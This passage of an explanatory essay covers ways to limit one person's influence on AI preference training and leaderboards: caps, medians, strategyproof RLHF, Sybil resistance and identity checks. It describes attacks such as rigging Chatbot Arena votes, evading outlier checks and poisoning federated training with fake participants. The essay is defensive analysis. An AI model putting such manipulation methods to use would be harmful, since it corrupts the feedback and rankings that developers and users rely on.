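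*Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (Rameshwar and Tandon, 2025) derives a cap on each person's contribution that minimizes the worst possible error in an average. For ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, the cap equals the number of ratings given by the person whose rank by volume is 2/ε, rounded up. At ε = 1 that is the second most active person, who has given two ratings in the running example. The method keeps all 2,000 of the heavy rater's ratings but restricts each to the range from 0.4995 to 0.5005, so together they can move the total by at most 2, the same limit that applies to everyone else.

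The worst-case error in the running example falls from 0.50 to 0.25, and nearly all the remaining error is bias. But Rameshwar and Tandon measure bias as the distance from the average of all ratings, and the heavy rater supplied half of those. A developer who wants to know what the average person prefers uses the cap to move away from that average. Much of the bias that privacy researchers try to keep small is therefore a benefit here, and a developer concerned with influence can set the cap lower than those researchers would.

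Unlike a thumbs-up, an accepted edit in a team's document may reflect the choices of several people, which makes each person's feedback harder to count. In *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy*, Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues (2025) keep a shared record only if all its owners select it and none of them exceeds their cap, which can differ from person to person. *It's My Data Too* (2025) found that this kind of selection is more likely to keep records with few owners. A coding assistant that used it would therefore learn more from people who work alone than from large teams.

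All of these limits require the developer to know which ratings came from the same person. Amin and colleagues observe that this means storing stable identifiers, such as account names, that the developer could otherwise delete. Identifiers also don't match people exactly. Someone who clears their cookies every day looks like a new user each time, so equal weights would count them as another person each day.

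## Combining people once each one's weight is limited

After limiting how much each person's ratings count, the developer still needs a rule for combining people's preferences into one default. If that rule is an average, one extreme report can shift the result a lot even though it counts only once.

Suppose five people with equal weight each say how long they want answers to be. They actually want 300, 350, 400, 450 and 500 words, so the mean and the median (the middle value) are both 400. The table shows what happens if the person who wants 500 words reports a different number.

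| Fifth person's report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (honest) | 400 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 400 |
| 5,000 | 1,300 | 400 |
| 320 | 364 | 350 |

This person gets a mean of exactly 500 by asking for 1,000 words. The median stays at 400 however large a number they report, and a report below 400 only moves it further from what they want. None of the other four can gain by misreporting either. With the median, nobody can gain by misreporting on any single scale where each person wants the result to be as close as possible to their own ideal.

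A thumbs-up button prevents people from entering extreme values such as 5,000, but extreme values can still arise when a developer infers how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose. Suppose the developer counts only ten comparisons per person and estimates each person's preference for short answers as log((s + 1)/(t + 1)), where s and t are the number of times they chose the short and long answers. Someone who chose the short answer six times gets 0.34, and someone who chose it all ten times gets 2.40. In an average, one person who always chooses the short answer therefore outweighs seven people who choose the long one six times out of ten.

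Per-person limits are still needed when combining ratings with a median. In the running example, the heavy rater supplies just over half of the ratings, so they would control the median of all the ratings, whereas they would have only about half of the influence on the mean.

### Learning a median from comparisons

Answers differ in many ways besides length, and raters usually compare answers instead of naming an ideal. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) extend the median to this setting. Like Wojtowicz and colleagues, they assume that each rater puts a fixed weight on each feature of an answer.

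They first prove how much damage one dishonest rater can do to an existing method called Pessimistic Social Welfare, which estimates everyone's weights and picks the behaviour with the highest total benefit. Their example has k raters, none of whom can report a weight above a maximum M. All but one care mildly about a single feature, say clarity, and their weights on it add up to M. The last rater cares only about rhyme. One of the two possible answers is very clear. The other is unclear and barely rhymes, but is full of bullet points, which nobody cares about.

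If everyone rates honestly, the method picks the clear answer. But if the last rater pretends to care only about bullet points, with the maximum weight M, that report matches everyone else's combined weight on clarity. The second answer has slightly more bullet points than the first has clarity, so it wins. The dishonest rater gains a trace of rhyme, while the others get nothing they wanted. Since the trace can be as small as we like, one rater can destroy almost all the benefit the method could have produced.

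Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an alternative that first estimates each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons alone, with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight across raters for each feature and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians the margins allow. In the example, the median weight on bullet points is zero, so the false report achieves nothing.

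If the developer knew what weights each rater was reporting, nobody could gain by lying. In practice the developer has to estimate them, and the errors leave some room for manipulation:

gain from misreporting ≤ C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

Here n is the number of comparisons per rater, d the number of features, δ a small chance that the bound fails, and C a constant. The factor κ is large when a rater's comparisons cover only a few of the things the model might do. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the possible gain. Extra ratings from one person therefore make the method harder to manipulate without adding to that person's weight. But 2,000 ratings of recipes barely strengthen the guarantee if the model also answers tax questions.

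The guarantee requires that the developer can adjust every feature independently of the others, which is unrealistic for features such as length and detail. Without an assumption of this kind, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any fully strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best possible one. Their proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which implies that when a vote can have three or more outcomes, the only strategyproof rule that doesn't involve chance is a dictatorship. Choosing the dictator at random, as pooled training in effect does under the random-labeler result, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose everyone has a different favourite but all share a second choice that they like almost as much. Whoever is chosen picks their own favourite, so the shared second choice never wins.

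The median method also needs a lot of data. If everyone is honest, its shortfall from the best possible average benefit is at most

C₁ × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + C₂ × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. More people reduce the first term but increase the second. To keep the second term steady while doubling the number of raters, a developer needs slightly more than four times as many comparisons from each. A paid panel might supply them, but chatbot users who give two ratings each won't.

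The first term also relies on the median preference approaching the average as more people take part. That happens when preferences are spread evenly around the average, but not when they are lopsided. If 60% of people give a feature a weight of 0 and 40% give it a weight of 1, the median stays at 0 and the average at about 0.4, however many people the developer asks.

### Giving each view a share of the answers

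A median produces one compromise for everybody. But a model answers similar questions many times, so it can divide its answers among the views people hold. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that under standard reward maximization without a drift penalty, the model instead always gives one of two answers if slightly more than half of the raters prefer it.

They propose two conditions instead. Let wₖ be the share of people whose favourite is answer k, and πₖ the probability that the model gives it. Population-proportional alignment requires

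πₖ ≥ α × wₖ for every answer k,

with α as close to 1 as possible. The second condition limits what a group can achieve if its members misreport together. Even then, the probability of their favourite must satisfy

πₖ ≤ γ₁ × wₖ + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1.

At γ₁ = 1, a group can't push its favourite's probability above the group's share of the population. A random dictatorship achieves this, but the developer has to know everyone's favourite, which anonymous comparisons don't reveal. Kim and colleagues show that two populations with different favourites can produce exactly the same results in every pairwise comparison. In one, three answers are each the favourite of a third of the people. In the other, two-thirds favour the first answer and nobody favours the second.

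Their method works with an upper limit instead. For each answer, it finds the rival that does best against it and records the share uₖ of people who still prefer answer k. The people whose favourite is k are all among them, so wₖ can't exceed uₖ. The model then gives each answer with a probability proportional to uₖ. If the group behind answer k manipulates its reports, the probability of that answer is at most

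uₖ / (uₖ + 1 − wₖ) ≤ (wₖ + 1)/2.

The second bound is loose, allowing a group with 10% of the population to reach 55% and one person in 1,000 to reach 50.05%. But an answer gets near these limits only if most other people also prefer it to each of its rivals. If one person in 1,000 favours an answer that everyone else ranks last, uₖ is 0.001 and the first bound is 0.1%.

These are shares of people only if everyone supplies the same number of comparisons, so a developer should limit each person's weight before applying the method.

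Proportional answers satisfy fewer people in head-to-head comparisons. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee every view a share and also always choose an answer that beats each rival in a majority vote. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, people preferred the standard method's choice to a randomly picked film 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the proportional method. But the proportional method gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share of the probability, based on its number of supporters, while the standard method gave most films none.

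An adjustable setting moves the method between these extremes. At an intermediate setting, misreporting by a single group raised the probability of its favourite film by less than 0.001 on average, compared with 0.061 under the standard method.

The loss in performance was smaller in one of the tests on a language model with 3 billion parameters. When invented groups preferred different styles of answer, the proportional version beat the original model 84.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for a version trained with DPO. When invented raters named their favourite colours, the figures were 62% and 86%.

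Dividing answers this way makes sense for tastes and perhaps for some contested values. On a question of fact, if a tenth of the raters held a false belief, about a tenth of the answers would repeat it.

### Protecting whoever benefits least

Maximin rules choose the behaviour under which the person who benefits least does as well as possible. This protects small minorities, who have little effect on an average, but it also means one person's report can determine the outcome.

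Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two raters, here called Dana and Eli. The figures measure how much each rater benefits from each of two possible answers.

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's true benefit | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Eli's true benefit | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Dana's benefit according to her false ratings | 0 | 0.75 |

With honest ratings, the lowest benefit is 0.50 under the first answer and 0.375 under the second, so the rule selects the first. Dana prefers the second, so she rates as if one of the first answer's features bothered her. This drops the lowest reported benefit under the first answer to zero, and the rule switches to the second. Dana's true benefit rises from 0.50 to 0.75, while Eli's falls.

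Adding 998 people with Eli's tastes wouldn't help him, because the lowest figure for each answer would stay the same and Dana would still decide for all 1,000. Limiting her to the weight of one rating wouldn't help either, because a minimum doesn't depend on weights.

A developer can reduce this leverage by applying the rule to large groups instead of individuals, so that Dana's ratings change only her group's average. But even if everyone is honest, a maximin rule rejects a change that would greatly help 999 people if it would slightly hurt the person who is already worst off.

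### A fixed limit on how far one person can move a score

The median protects against extreme reports only if enough other people have rated the same thing. When only one person rates an answer, the median and the mean both equal that person's score. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) study systems with so many items that most people rate only a few. They define a property called Lipschitz resilience, which requires that removing any one person's ratings changes no item's score by more than a fixed amount L. A group of F people can then move a score by at most F × L.

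The rule they propose for a single item is a regularized median. If θᵢ is person i's score for the item, the overall score is the number z that minimizes

z²/(2L) + Σᵢ |z − θᵢ|.

The first term pulls the score toward zero with a force of z/L, which grows with distance from zero. Each person pulls the score toward their own rating with a force of 1, no matter how extreme that rating is. With L = 0.1, one person who rates an item at 1,000 moves its score only from 0 to 0.1. Ten people who rate it at 3 bring the score to 1, and it takes 30 to reach 3. More people who agree then have no effect, and the result is the ordinary median.

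Limits on ratings can't handle the case where one person rates a subject that nobody else rates. The regularized median handles it by keeping the score near its starting value, but this makes an excellent item with few raters look ordinary. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no rule with this property can reliably recover a preference that only a majority of active raters share.

A version of the rule has run since September 2023 on Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which they would recommend more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 10,000 active users had made more than 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos. Tournesol first turns each contributor's comparisons into one score per video. Comparing a video many times makes that person's score more certain, which can give it more influence, but their voting right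 on the video never exceeds 1.

Tournesol sets L at 0.1 and converts each combined score x to a scale from −100 to 100 with the formula 100x / √(1 + x²). The table shows the highest score that a few contributors with full voting rights can produce.

| Contributors | Highest x | Highest displayed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 28.7 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 70.7 |

The site recommends only videos that score at least 20, which requires ratings from at least three people, however enthusiastic they are. Private ratings count half, because outsiders can't check them, so it would take at least five people who rated privately.

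Hoang and colleagues chose L by checking how it affected real scores. With L at 0.2, just three contributors could push a video above 40, but at 0.05 they feared that only videos with very many raters would stand out. In their simulations, when most users were trustworthy, a larger L made the scores more accurate, while a smaller L gave more protection against users who reversed all their ratings.

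The site also favours videos that nearly everyone rates well over those that half the community loves and half hates. It does this by replacing the median with a quantile, which can give more weight to unfavourable scores.

Very active contributors still have more influence than others. People use rating scales differently, so Tournesol converts everyone's scores to a common scale, which it takes from the 100 sufficiently trusted people who have compared the most videos. The limit L applies to each video separately, so someone who rates 1,000 videos can move 1,000 scores.

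Tournesol's scores are separate numbers, whereas a language model's answers all depend on the same weights. Limiting each answer's reward score therefore doesn't strictly limit how much one person can change the trained model. The rule fits better where a developer scores separate items, such as proposed changes to the default or candidate training examples.

### Paying for stronger votes

Under the median, a person's influence doesn't depend on how strongly they feel. Quadratic voting, an idea from economics, lets people express that strength. Each person receives the same number of credits to divide among several questions, and casting v votes on a question uses v² credits. With 100 credits, someone can cast ten votes on one question, five on each of four, or one on each of a hundred.

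The first vote on a question costs one credit, the second three more and the third five more. People should keep buying votes until the next one costs more than it is worth to them. If each vote is worth u to a person and each credit is worth c, they do best by choosing v to maximize

u × v − c × v²,

which gives v = u/(2c). Someone who cares twice as much therefore casts twice as many votes. If every vote cost one credit, people would have no reason to stop, and would put their whole budget on the question they cared about most.

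The square-root rule for ratings, f(n) = √n, has the same shape, since 400 ratings count as 20, but ratings don't use up a budget. If the developer applied the rule to each subject separately, the heavy rater could give 400 ratings on each of five subjects and get a weight of 20 on all five. With a budget of 400 credits, 20 votes on one subject would leave no credits for the others. Unlike unlimited ratings, votes from a budget therefore show what people will give up other votes for.

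Quadratic voting isn't fully strategyproof, because people may save their credits for close questions instead of spending them on ones whose outcome seems certain. The method also depends on each person having only one budget. Someone who could split 100 credits among 100 accounts would cast 100 votes on a question instead of ten.

Voting with a budget of credits doesn't suit thumbs-up buttons, because people can't budget for answers they haven't seen yet. It would work better for an occasional consultation in which the developer lists 20 possible changes to the default and asks users to divide their credits among them.

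### Mild majorities and strong minorities

Suppose a developer is deciding whether a chatbot should add emoji to its answers. Of 1,000 users, 900 slightly prefer emoji, and each would gain one unit of benefit. The other 100 use screen readers that read out the name of every emoji, and each would lose 20 units. In total, users would gain 900 units and lose 2,000. Yet a majority vote favours emoji by nine to one, and so does the median if people's preferences are on a single scale. A rule that picks one user at random and follows their preference would add emoji 90% of the time.

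Exaggeration has no effect under these rules because they don't take into account how strongly people feel, but this also means that a serious need counts no more than a mild preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under any random dictatorship whose weights the developer fixes in advance, the total benefit can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible, depending on people's preferences. The worst case arises when a small group has a very strong preference and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way.

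This pattern didn't appear in any of the four datasets studied, which recorded real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. On kidney allocation and food donations, people mostly agreed on what was better and differed in how much they cared. The random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible benefit in all four datasets, and it lost less where majorities were larger. But datasets of ordinary choices may contain few conflicts like the screen reader case, so a developer can't assume that such conflicts are equally rare in a product with millions of users.

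Personal settings can resolve the emoji dispute for users who find them. For everyone else, and for behaviour that a setting can't change, a developer can add limits on harm. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximize total benefit on the condition that each person i's benefit stays above a floor bᵢ. This gives the same solution as maximizing an ordinary weighted total in which some people's weights rise from wᵢ to wᵢ + ηᵢ. The extra weight ηᵢ is zero for anyone who would be above the floor anyway, so extra influence goes to people the default would otherwise harm, regardless of how many ratings they give.

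The floor lowers the total benefit when the majority's gain is larger than the minority's loss. Suppose the screen-reader users would lose only five units each, so that adding emoji produces a net gain of 400. Always adding them would then be 200 units better than a coin toss between the two options. If the floor requires that nobody do worse than under the coin toss, and emoji are the only issue, the model can add them to at most half of its answers, so the net benefit over the coin toss falls to zero.

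Among the annotators who compared chatbot answers, even the model with the highest total benefit left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. Floors on each person's benefit prevented harm beyond the chosen level, but average benefit fell further as Wojtowicz and colleagues raised the floors. A few people accounted for this drop, and removing one of them from the data made everybody else better off.

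A floor for each individual can therefore restore the leverage that a maximin rule gives one person. Maximin is the special case in which the developer sets the floor as high as it can go for everyone at once. Suppose someone reports, sincerely or not, preferences that are the exact reverse of the average. Anything that benefits people on average then appears to harm this person, so a floor at the coin-toss level holds the average benefit at zero. If a looser floor let each person lose up to 10% of the most they could gain, this person could still hold the average benefit to 10% of its maximum.

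Wojtowicz and colleagues note that floors can also apply to groups. A floor on the average for screen-reader users would protect them without giving any single member a veto, provided the group is large enough that one report barely changes that average. The developer would have to decide which groups to protect and confirm who belongs to them.

They also describe a constraint in the other direction, which limits how much everyone else may lose when the model accommodates one person. It reduces that person's weight relative to other people's, which would restrain the contrarian. But it could also restrain someone with a rare and genuine need, and a developer can't tell the two apart from ratings alone.

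## Stopping one person from counting as many

In practice, a developer can only limit ratings per account, not per person. The heavy rater in the running example could open 1,000 accounts and give two ratings from each, and the developer couldn't tell these accounts from those of the occasional raters by volume alone. Security researchers call these duplicate accounts Sybil accounts.

### What splitting gains

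Someone who spreads n ratings evenly over k accounts gets a total weight of k × f(n/k), where f is the developer's rule for converting the number of ratings from an account into weight. Under the square-root rule, 100 ratings have a total weight of 10 if they come from one account and 100 if they come from 100 accounts.

Every saturating curve has this weakness. If f starts at zero and flattens as n grows, it never falls below the straight line from zero to f(n). At n/k, that line has a height of f(n)/k, so

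f(n/k) ≥ f(n)/k, and therefore k × f(n/k) ≥ f(n).

The two sides are equal for every n and k only if f is itself a straight line, as in pooled training.

No weighting curve can both cap an account's influence and ensure that a person never gains influence by splitting ratings across accounts. To prevent that gain, n ratings from one account must weigh at least as much as single ratings from n accounts, so f(n) ≥ n × f(1). An account's weight must then grow at least in proportion to its ratings, which rules out a cap. A steeper curve such as f(n) = n² would penalize splitting, but it would give heavy raters more influence than pooled training does.

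The table shows the heavy rater's share of influence as they split their 2,000 ratings among more accounts. The other 999 people still give two ratings each.

| Rule | 1 account | 10 accounts | 100 accounts | 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (pooled training) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Square root | 3.1% | 9.1% | 24% | 50% |
| Cap of 10 ratings | 0.5% | 4.8% | 33% | 50% |
| Correlation formula (ρ = 0.2) | 0.3% | 2.9% | 20% | 50% |
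| Equal weight per person | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50% |

With 1,000 accounts, the heavy rater has the same share as under pooled training. With 2,000 accounts and one rating from each, equal weighting would give them 67%, which is worse than having no limit.

Other rules for combining people's feedback have the same problem. A regularized median moves by at most L for each person, but someone with ten accounts can move it by as much as 10 × L. On Tournesol, where a recommendation takes at least three contributors, one person with three accounts could meet that minimum alone if the site gave all three full voting rights.

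### Voting rules that resist false names

John Douceur named the problem in 2002, after a book about a woman said to have many personalities. His paper *The Sybil Attack* asks how computers in a network could tell that two identities belong to different machines when no central authority issues the identities. They could set every identity a puzzle that takes up a machine's full capacity, but an attacker whose machine is ten times as powerful as the weakest honest one could still pass as ten. If the puzzles weren't all set at the same moment, one machine could solve them in turn and pass as any number. Accepted identities could vouch for new ones, but enough fakes could vouch for more fakes. Douceur concluded that, without a central authority, such attacks are always possible under realistic conditions.

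Another approach is to accept that people may have many accounts and look for a voting rule that makes extra accounts useless. Vincent Conitzer worked out what such rules look like in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2008). He requires that nobody gain by voting from a second account and that nobody do worse by voting than by staying away. Suppose the two options are short and thorough answers, and let P(a, b) be the chance that short answers win when a accounts vote for them and b accounts vote for thorough ones. Once someone has voted for short answers, the first condition prevents another such vote from raising P, and the second prevents it from lowering P. Further votes for short answers therefore leave P unchanged, and the same is true of votes for thorough ones.

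The result can therefore depend only on whether each option has any supporters. If both do, and the rule treats the options alike, each wins half the time. In the running example, if one person wanted short answers and 999 wanted thorough ones, the developer would toss a coin. With more than two options, the best such rules pick two at random and choose between them in the same way. These rules hardly respond to what people want.

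Liad Wagman and Conitzer showed in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (2008) that even a small cost per extra vote changes this. Suppose each additional vote costs a fraction c of what it is worth to a person to get their way. A rule can then let every vote raise an option's chance by up to c without making extra votes worth buying. One simple rule with this property is

P = ½ + c × (a − b), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

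If c is 0.0001, the 999 people who want thorough answers get them 60% of the time. If c is 0.001, they always get them. A majority's lead grows with the number of voters, so in a large population a very small cost is enough to protect it. Wagman and Conitzer proved that under their best rule, the majority's chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. But c is relative to what the voter stands to gain, so a dollar per account may be a tiny c for a company whose product depends on the result.

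### How many votes it takes to move a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor writes a prompt and picks the better of two answers from models whose names are hidden. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes, much as a developer fits a reward model to comparisons.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with the site's developers to simulate adding rigged votes to a record of 1,670,250 real votes from 477,322 users. Moving one of the top five models up or down one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes, and six of the eight possible moves took fewer than 1,000. Moving the fifth model to first place took 3,127. Among five models near the bottom of the table, moving one place took 126 to 259 votes. An attacker would have to enter far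 more prompts than votes, because the site pairs models largely at random and most pairs don't include the target model. The top-five move that needed the fewest votes, 163, needed about 10,000 prompts.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated attacks on about 1.7 million votes across 129 models and found that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank. With 20,000 rigged votes, the best methods raised models by about ten places on average. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced that gain by only about one place.

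Neither team cast rigged votes on the live site, and Arena's developers told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. The site has since grown, and Arena reports more than 82 million votes. That should make established models' ratings harder to move, but every new model starts with few votes. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site lists a model once its rating has stabilized, after at least 1,000 votes. If a model has won half of 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, 100 extra wins raise its win rate to 54.5%. For the model with the most votes in Huang and colleagues' top five, 77,509, they would raise it from 50% to only 50.06%. Ratings of new models, like those of subjects that few people rate, are therefore easier to move.

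### Arena's defences

When Huang and colleagues published their results, Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and a check for unusual voters. It was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a Google service that tries to tell people from programs.

Arena's current rules limit voting speed and access more than one person's influence on the ranking. According to its *FAQ*, people may cast as many votes as they like, though only votes on models with hidden names affect the ranking. The published ranking policy sets no cap per voter. Arena reweights votes to correct for how often it shows each model, but the policy includes no similar correction for how often each person votes.

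To open an Arena account, people need a Google login or an email address they can confirm, and Arena doesn't accept temporary addresses. Its help page lists image and video comparisons among the modes that require a login, but not ordinary text comparisons. People who haven't logged in face tighter rate limits. Arena limits the use of each model and the total number of chats, and in May 2026 it introduced a daily usage limit for everyone. By August, it was testing a system of daily credits, which text and code comparisons don't use up. These limits also save computing costs, so stopping vote rigging isn't their only purpose.

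Huang and colleagues propose a check for unusual voters. It calculates how likely an ordinary user would be to cast a given person's votes, then does the same for many simulated users. It flags the person if fewer than 1% of the simulated records are at least as unlikely. About 1% of honest users will therefore be flagged too. If all 477,322 users in the dataset were honest, checking each of them once would still flag almost 4,800. Users in the dataset averaged 3.5 votes each, which is too few to reveal much about anyone, and a person with many accounts can keep each one's record just as short.

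The check caught simulated attackers who voted carelessly but missed those who voted like everyone else whenever they had no stake in the result. Huang and colleagues could detect the attackers it missed by adding random noise to the published scores, because anyone who used the public ranking to imitate ordinary voters would copy the errors the noise introduced. Adding more noise exposed more attackers but made the ranking less accurate.

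Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes that contradicted a model's record. At the strictest setting, the filter threw out any vote for a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning the comparison, yet the best attacks still raised their target model six or seven places. Such a filter would be a bad choice for ratings that shape a shared default. If 25% of people prefer short answers, it could delete all of their votes and make it look as if nobody does.

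### What an attack costs

Since none of these defences can stop a determined attacker, Huang and colleagues judge them by how much they add to the bill:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × price per account + N × price per action + preparation.

Here N is the number of actions (votes or prompts) the attack needs, m is the number each account can take before the site blocks it, and the brackets mean rounding up. The estimated cost of preparation is no more than $440. With no limits on accounts, m is unlimited and one account is enough, so preparation is nearly the whole cost.

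Moving the fifth model up to fourth place took 322 votes and about 18,000 prompts in the simulation. If each account could send only 20 prompts in total, the attacker would need 900 accounts, which would add $900 to the cost at an assumed price of $1 each. But if the limit were 20 prompts a day, an attacker who waited 30 days could send 600 from each account and would need only 30 accounts. A daily limit mostly delays the attack, which gives the developer a chance to notice it. Waiting doesn't help an attacker get around a limit on the total that ever counts from each account.

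A site can also make each action cost more. Attackers can pay services to solve the puzzles meant to stop bots, so requiring a puzzle with every vote adds a small charge per vote. Huang and colleagues estimate that refusing repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per action, or $39,600 for 18,000 prompts. But Min and colleagues' attacks still worked with new prompts, so a skilled attacker might avoid much of that cost.

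The attacker's cost also depends on how the feedback system weights ratings. Suppose that an attacker in the running example wants 10% of the influence, competing with the 999 occasional raters, and that each rating costs one cent in time or computing. The table gives the lowest total cost when the attacker chooses the best number of ratings per account.

| Rule | If accounts are free | If an account costs $1 |
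|---|---|---|
| Linear (pooled training) | $2.22 | $3 |
| Square root | $1.57 | $31 |
| Cap of 10 ratings | $2.22 | $25 |
| Correlation formula (ρ = 0.2) | $1.85 | $53 |
| Equal weight per person | $1.11 | $112 |

Equal weighting is the cheapest rule to attack when accounts are free, but the most expensive when each account costs a dollar. A developer who gives every account the same weight should therefore first make accounts hard to get in bulk. Until then, a limit on volume will stop an enthusiast who rates all day from one account, but not someone who opens many accounts to get around it.

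With a million users instead of 1,000, the $112 figure would rise to about $112,000, but only on subjects that most users rate.

### Accounts that behave alike

If one person runs 100 accounts, the accounts' ratings will probably resemble one another, so a developer could give less weight to accounts that look too similar. The best evidence on this comes from federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient records. Each trains the model on its own data and sends in the resulting changes, called an update.

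In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) divided the records of 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals and trained a model to predict which patients had died. They then added 2 to 15 fake hospitals. Their main measure was the chance that the model would rank a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and most methods scored between 0.87 and 0.90 without an attack.

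With plain averaging, five fake participants that all sent the same random update lowered the score to 0.57. Taking the median of the updates kept it at 0.89, but with ten fakes, half of all participants, the median failed completely and the score was 0.50. A method called FoolsGold compares participants' update histories and gives very little weight to those that are too similar. It gave the identical fakes no weight, and the score stayed at 0.89 even when they made up 60% of the participants.

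Tertulino and colleagues then made the fakes differ from one another. The honest hospitals were all learning from real patients, so their updates were now more alike than the fakes' were, and FoolsGold treated the honest hospitals as copies. Five fakes went from about a third of the total weight to all of it in 16 rounds, and the score dropped to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

The experiment used a tiny model and only ten honest participants, and it didn't involve rating answers. But the reason for the failure also applies to ratings. The 999 people who like thorough answers agree with one another, so a method that treats agreement as a sign of fraud would reduce their weight and leave a lone dissenter's unchanged. Two ratings per person also provide far less to compare than a hospital's update, which summarizes thousands of records.

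A developer can avoid penalizing people for agreeing with each other by comparing accounts on details unrelated to their opinions. If 300 accounts were opened within the same minute and use the same payment card, they probably belong to one person, whatever ratings they give. A shared internet address is weaker evidence, because everyone in a library or student residence may have the same one.

### Proof that raters are different people

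Tertulino and colleagues also tested an identity check. A trusted body, such as a licensing board, issued each real hospital a digital credential, and the system rejected updates from anyone without one. This blocked every fake, however it behaved, even when fakes were 60% of the participants. The score was the same as without an attack.

The check did not stop credentialed hospitals from sending bad data. When the two largest reversed their labels, the average score under plain averaging fell to 0.41. Combining the check with the median kept it at 0.89. A feedback system likewise needs both an identity check, to stop one person from counting as many, and a robust way of combining ratings, to limit each person's influence.

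Hospitals can be identified by their licences, but most chatbot users have given the developer only an email address. Phone numbers are harder to get in bulk than email addresses, and paid subscriptions are harder still, though counting only subscribers would leave the decision to people who can afford to pay. Developers can also give ratings from new accounts less weight at first. This is unfair to honest newcomers, and Tertulino and colleagues point out that a patient attacker can build a good reputation before attacking.

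Government identity documents are stronger evidence, but they require people to tell an AI company who they are. Their conversations may include medical questions or criticism of their employer, and a leak would connect these to their names. The World Bank estimates that more than 800 million people have no official identity document.

Proof-of-personhood schemes try to verify that someone is a distinct person without identifying them. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which an issuer gives each person one credential, and cryptography turns it into a different pseudonym for every service. A chatbot company would recognize someone who tried to register twice, but it couldn't learn their name or link them to their accounts elsewhere.

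The issuer still has to make sure that nobody gets two credentials. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises to do this. Kenya suspended its operations in 2023, and in 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data. Other schemes ask existing members to vouch for new ones, but then fakes can vouch for other fakes, a problem Douceur described. Some researchers have proposed simultaneous public gatherings where each person receives one token. This meets Douceur's requirement that everybody take the test at once, since nobody can be in two places, but it excludes people who can't travel or have to work that day.

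Even under a perfect scheme, an attacker can get extra accounts, because people can sell or lend their credentials. The attacker pays whatever a real person will accept for a credential that person may not otherwise use. For hospitals, Tertulino and colleagues note that getting a fake identity becomes as hard as deceiving or corrupting the issuer.

Identity checks also change who takes part. Huang and colleagues warn that people may use a site differently once they are no longer anonymous. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 users whether a chatbot should remember past conversations by default. Of these, 700 would verify their identity, and 30% of them oppose the default. The other 300 would refuse, and 60% of them oppose it. The true figure is 39%, but a developer who counts only verified users will get 30%. Without a check, an attacker who supports the default would need 300 fake accounts to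 distort the result that much. If the developer expects fewer than that, the check will distort the result more than the attack would.

A compromise is to accept ratings from unverified accounts but limit their combined weight. In this example, the developer could give verified users 70% of the influence and everyone else 30%. The result would then be the true 39% with no fake accounts and about 22% with 10,000 of them, compared with 3.5% if every account counted equally. Lowering the unverified group's share to 10% would keep the result above 27% under any attack, but would lower it from 39% to 33% when there was no attack.

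## Telling a coordinated campaign from real agreement

Suppose a chatbot's answers about a tax form usually draw ratings from 200 people a week, one each, and 12% are negative. One Tuesday, another 600 people rate those answers, and 95% of them press thumbs-down. The negative share for the week jumps to 74%. All 600 are real people with one account each, so they pass an identity check. Since nobody rated twice, capping the number of ratings per person or weighting each person equally doesn't change the 74%.

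Suppose 600 people mark down a model's answers about a tax. Someone on a forum may have asked members to do this because they dislike the tax. That would be brigading, in which real people coordinate their ratings to push a result. Or an update may have made the model give last year's deadline, and the 600 people may have noticed. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 931,640 Reddit posts, found that communities for and against generative AI use voting and reporting tools against each other. Data poisoning made up only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions counted in these communities.

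How much coordination matters depends on whether the ratings reflect facts or preferences. If 600 people each looked up the deadline, the developer has 600 checks of a fact, but if they all trusted one forum post, it has little more than one. The formula for effective sample size works for groups as well as for one person's ratings. With a correlation of 0.5 between members' errors, 600 ratings are worth about two independent ones. Preferences are different, because people who sign a petition after a friend sends them the link may still mean it. But the developer can't infer from their signatures what everyone else wants.

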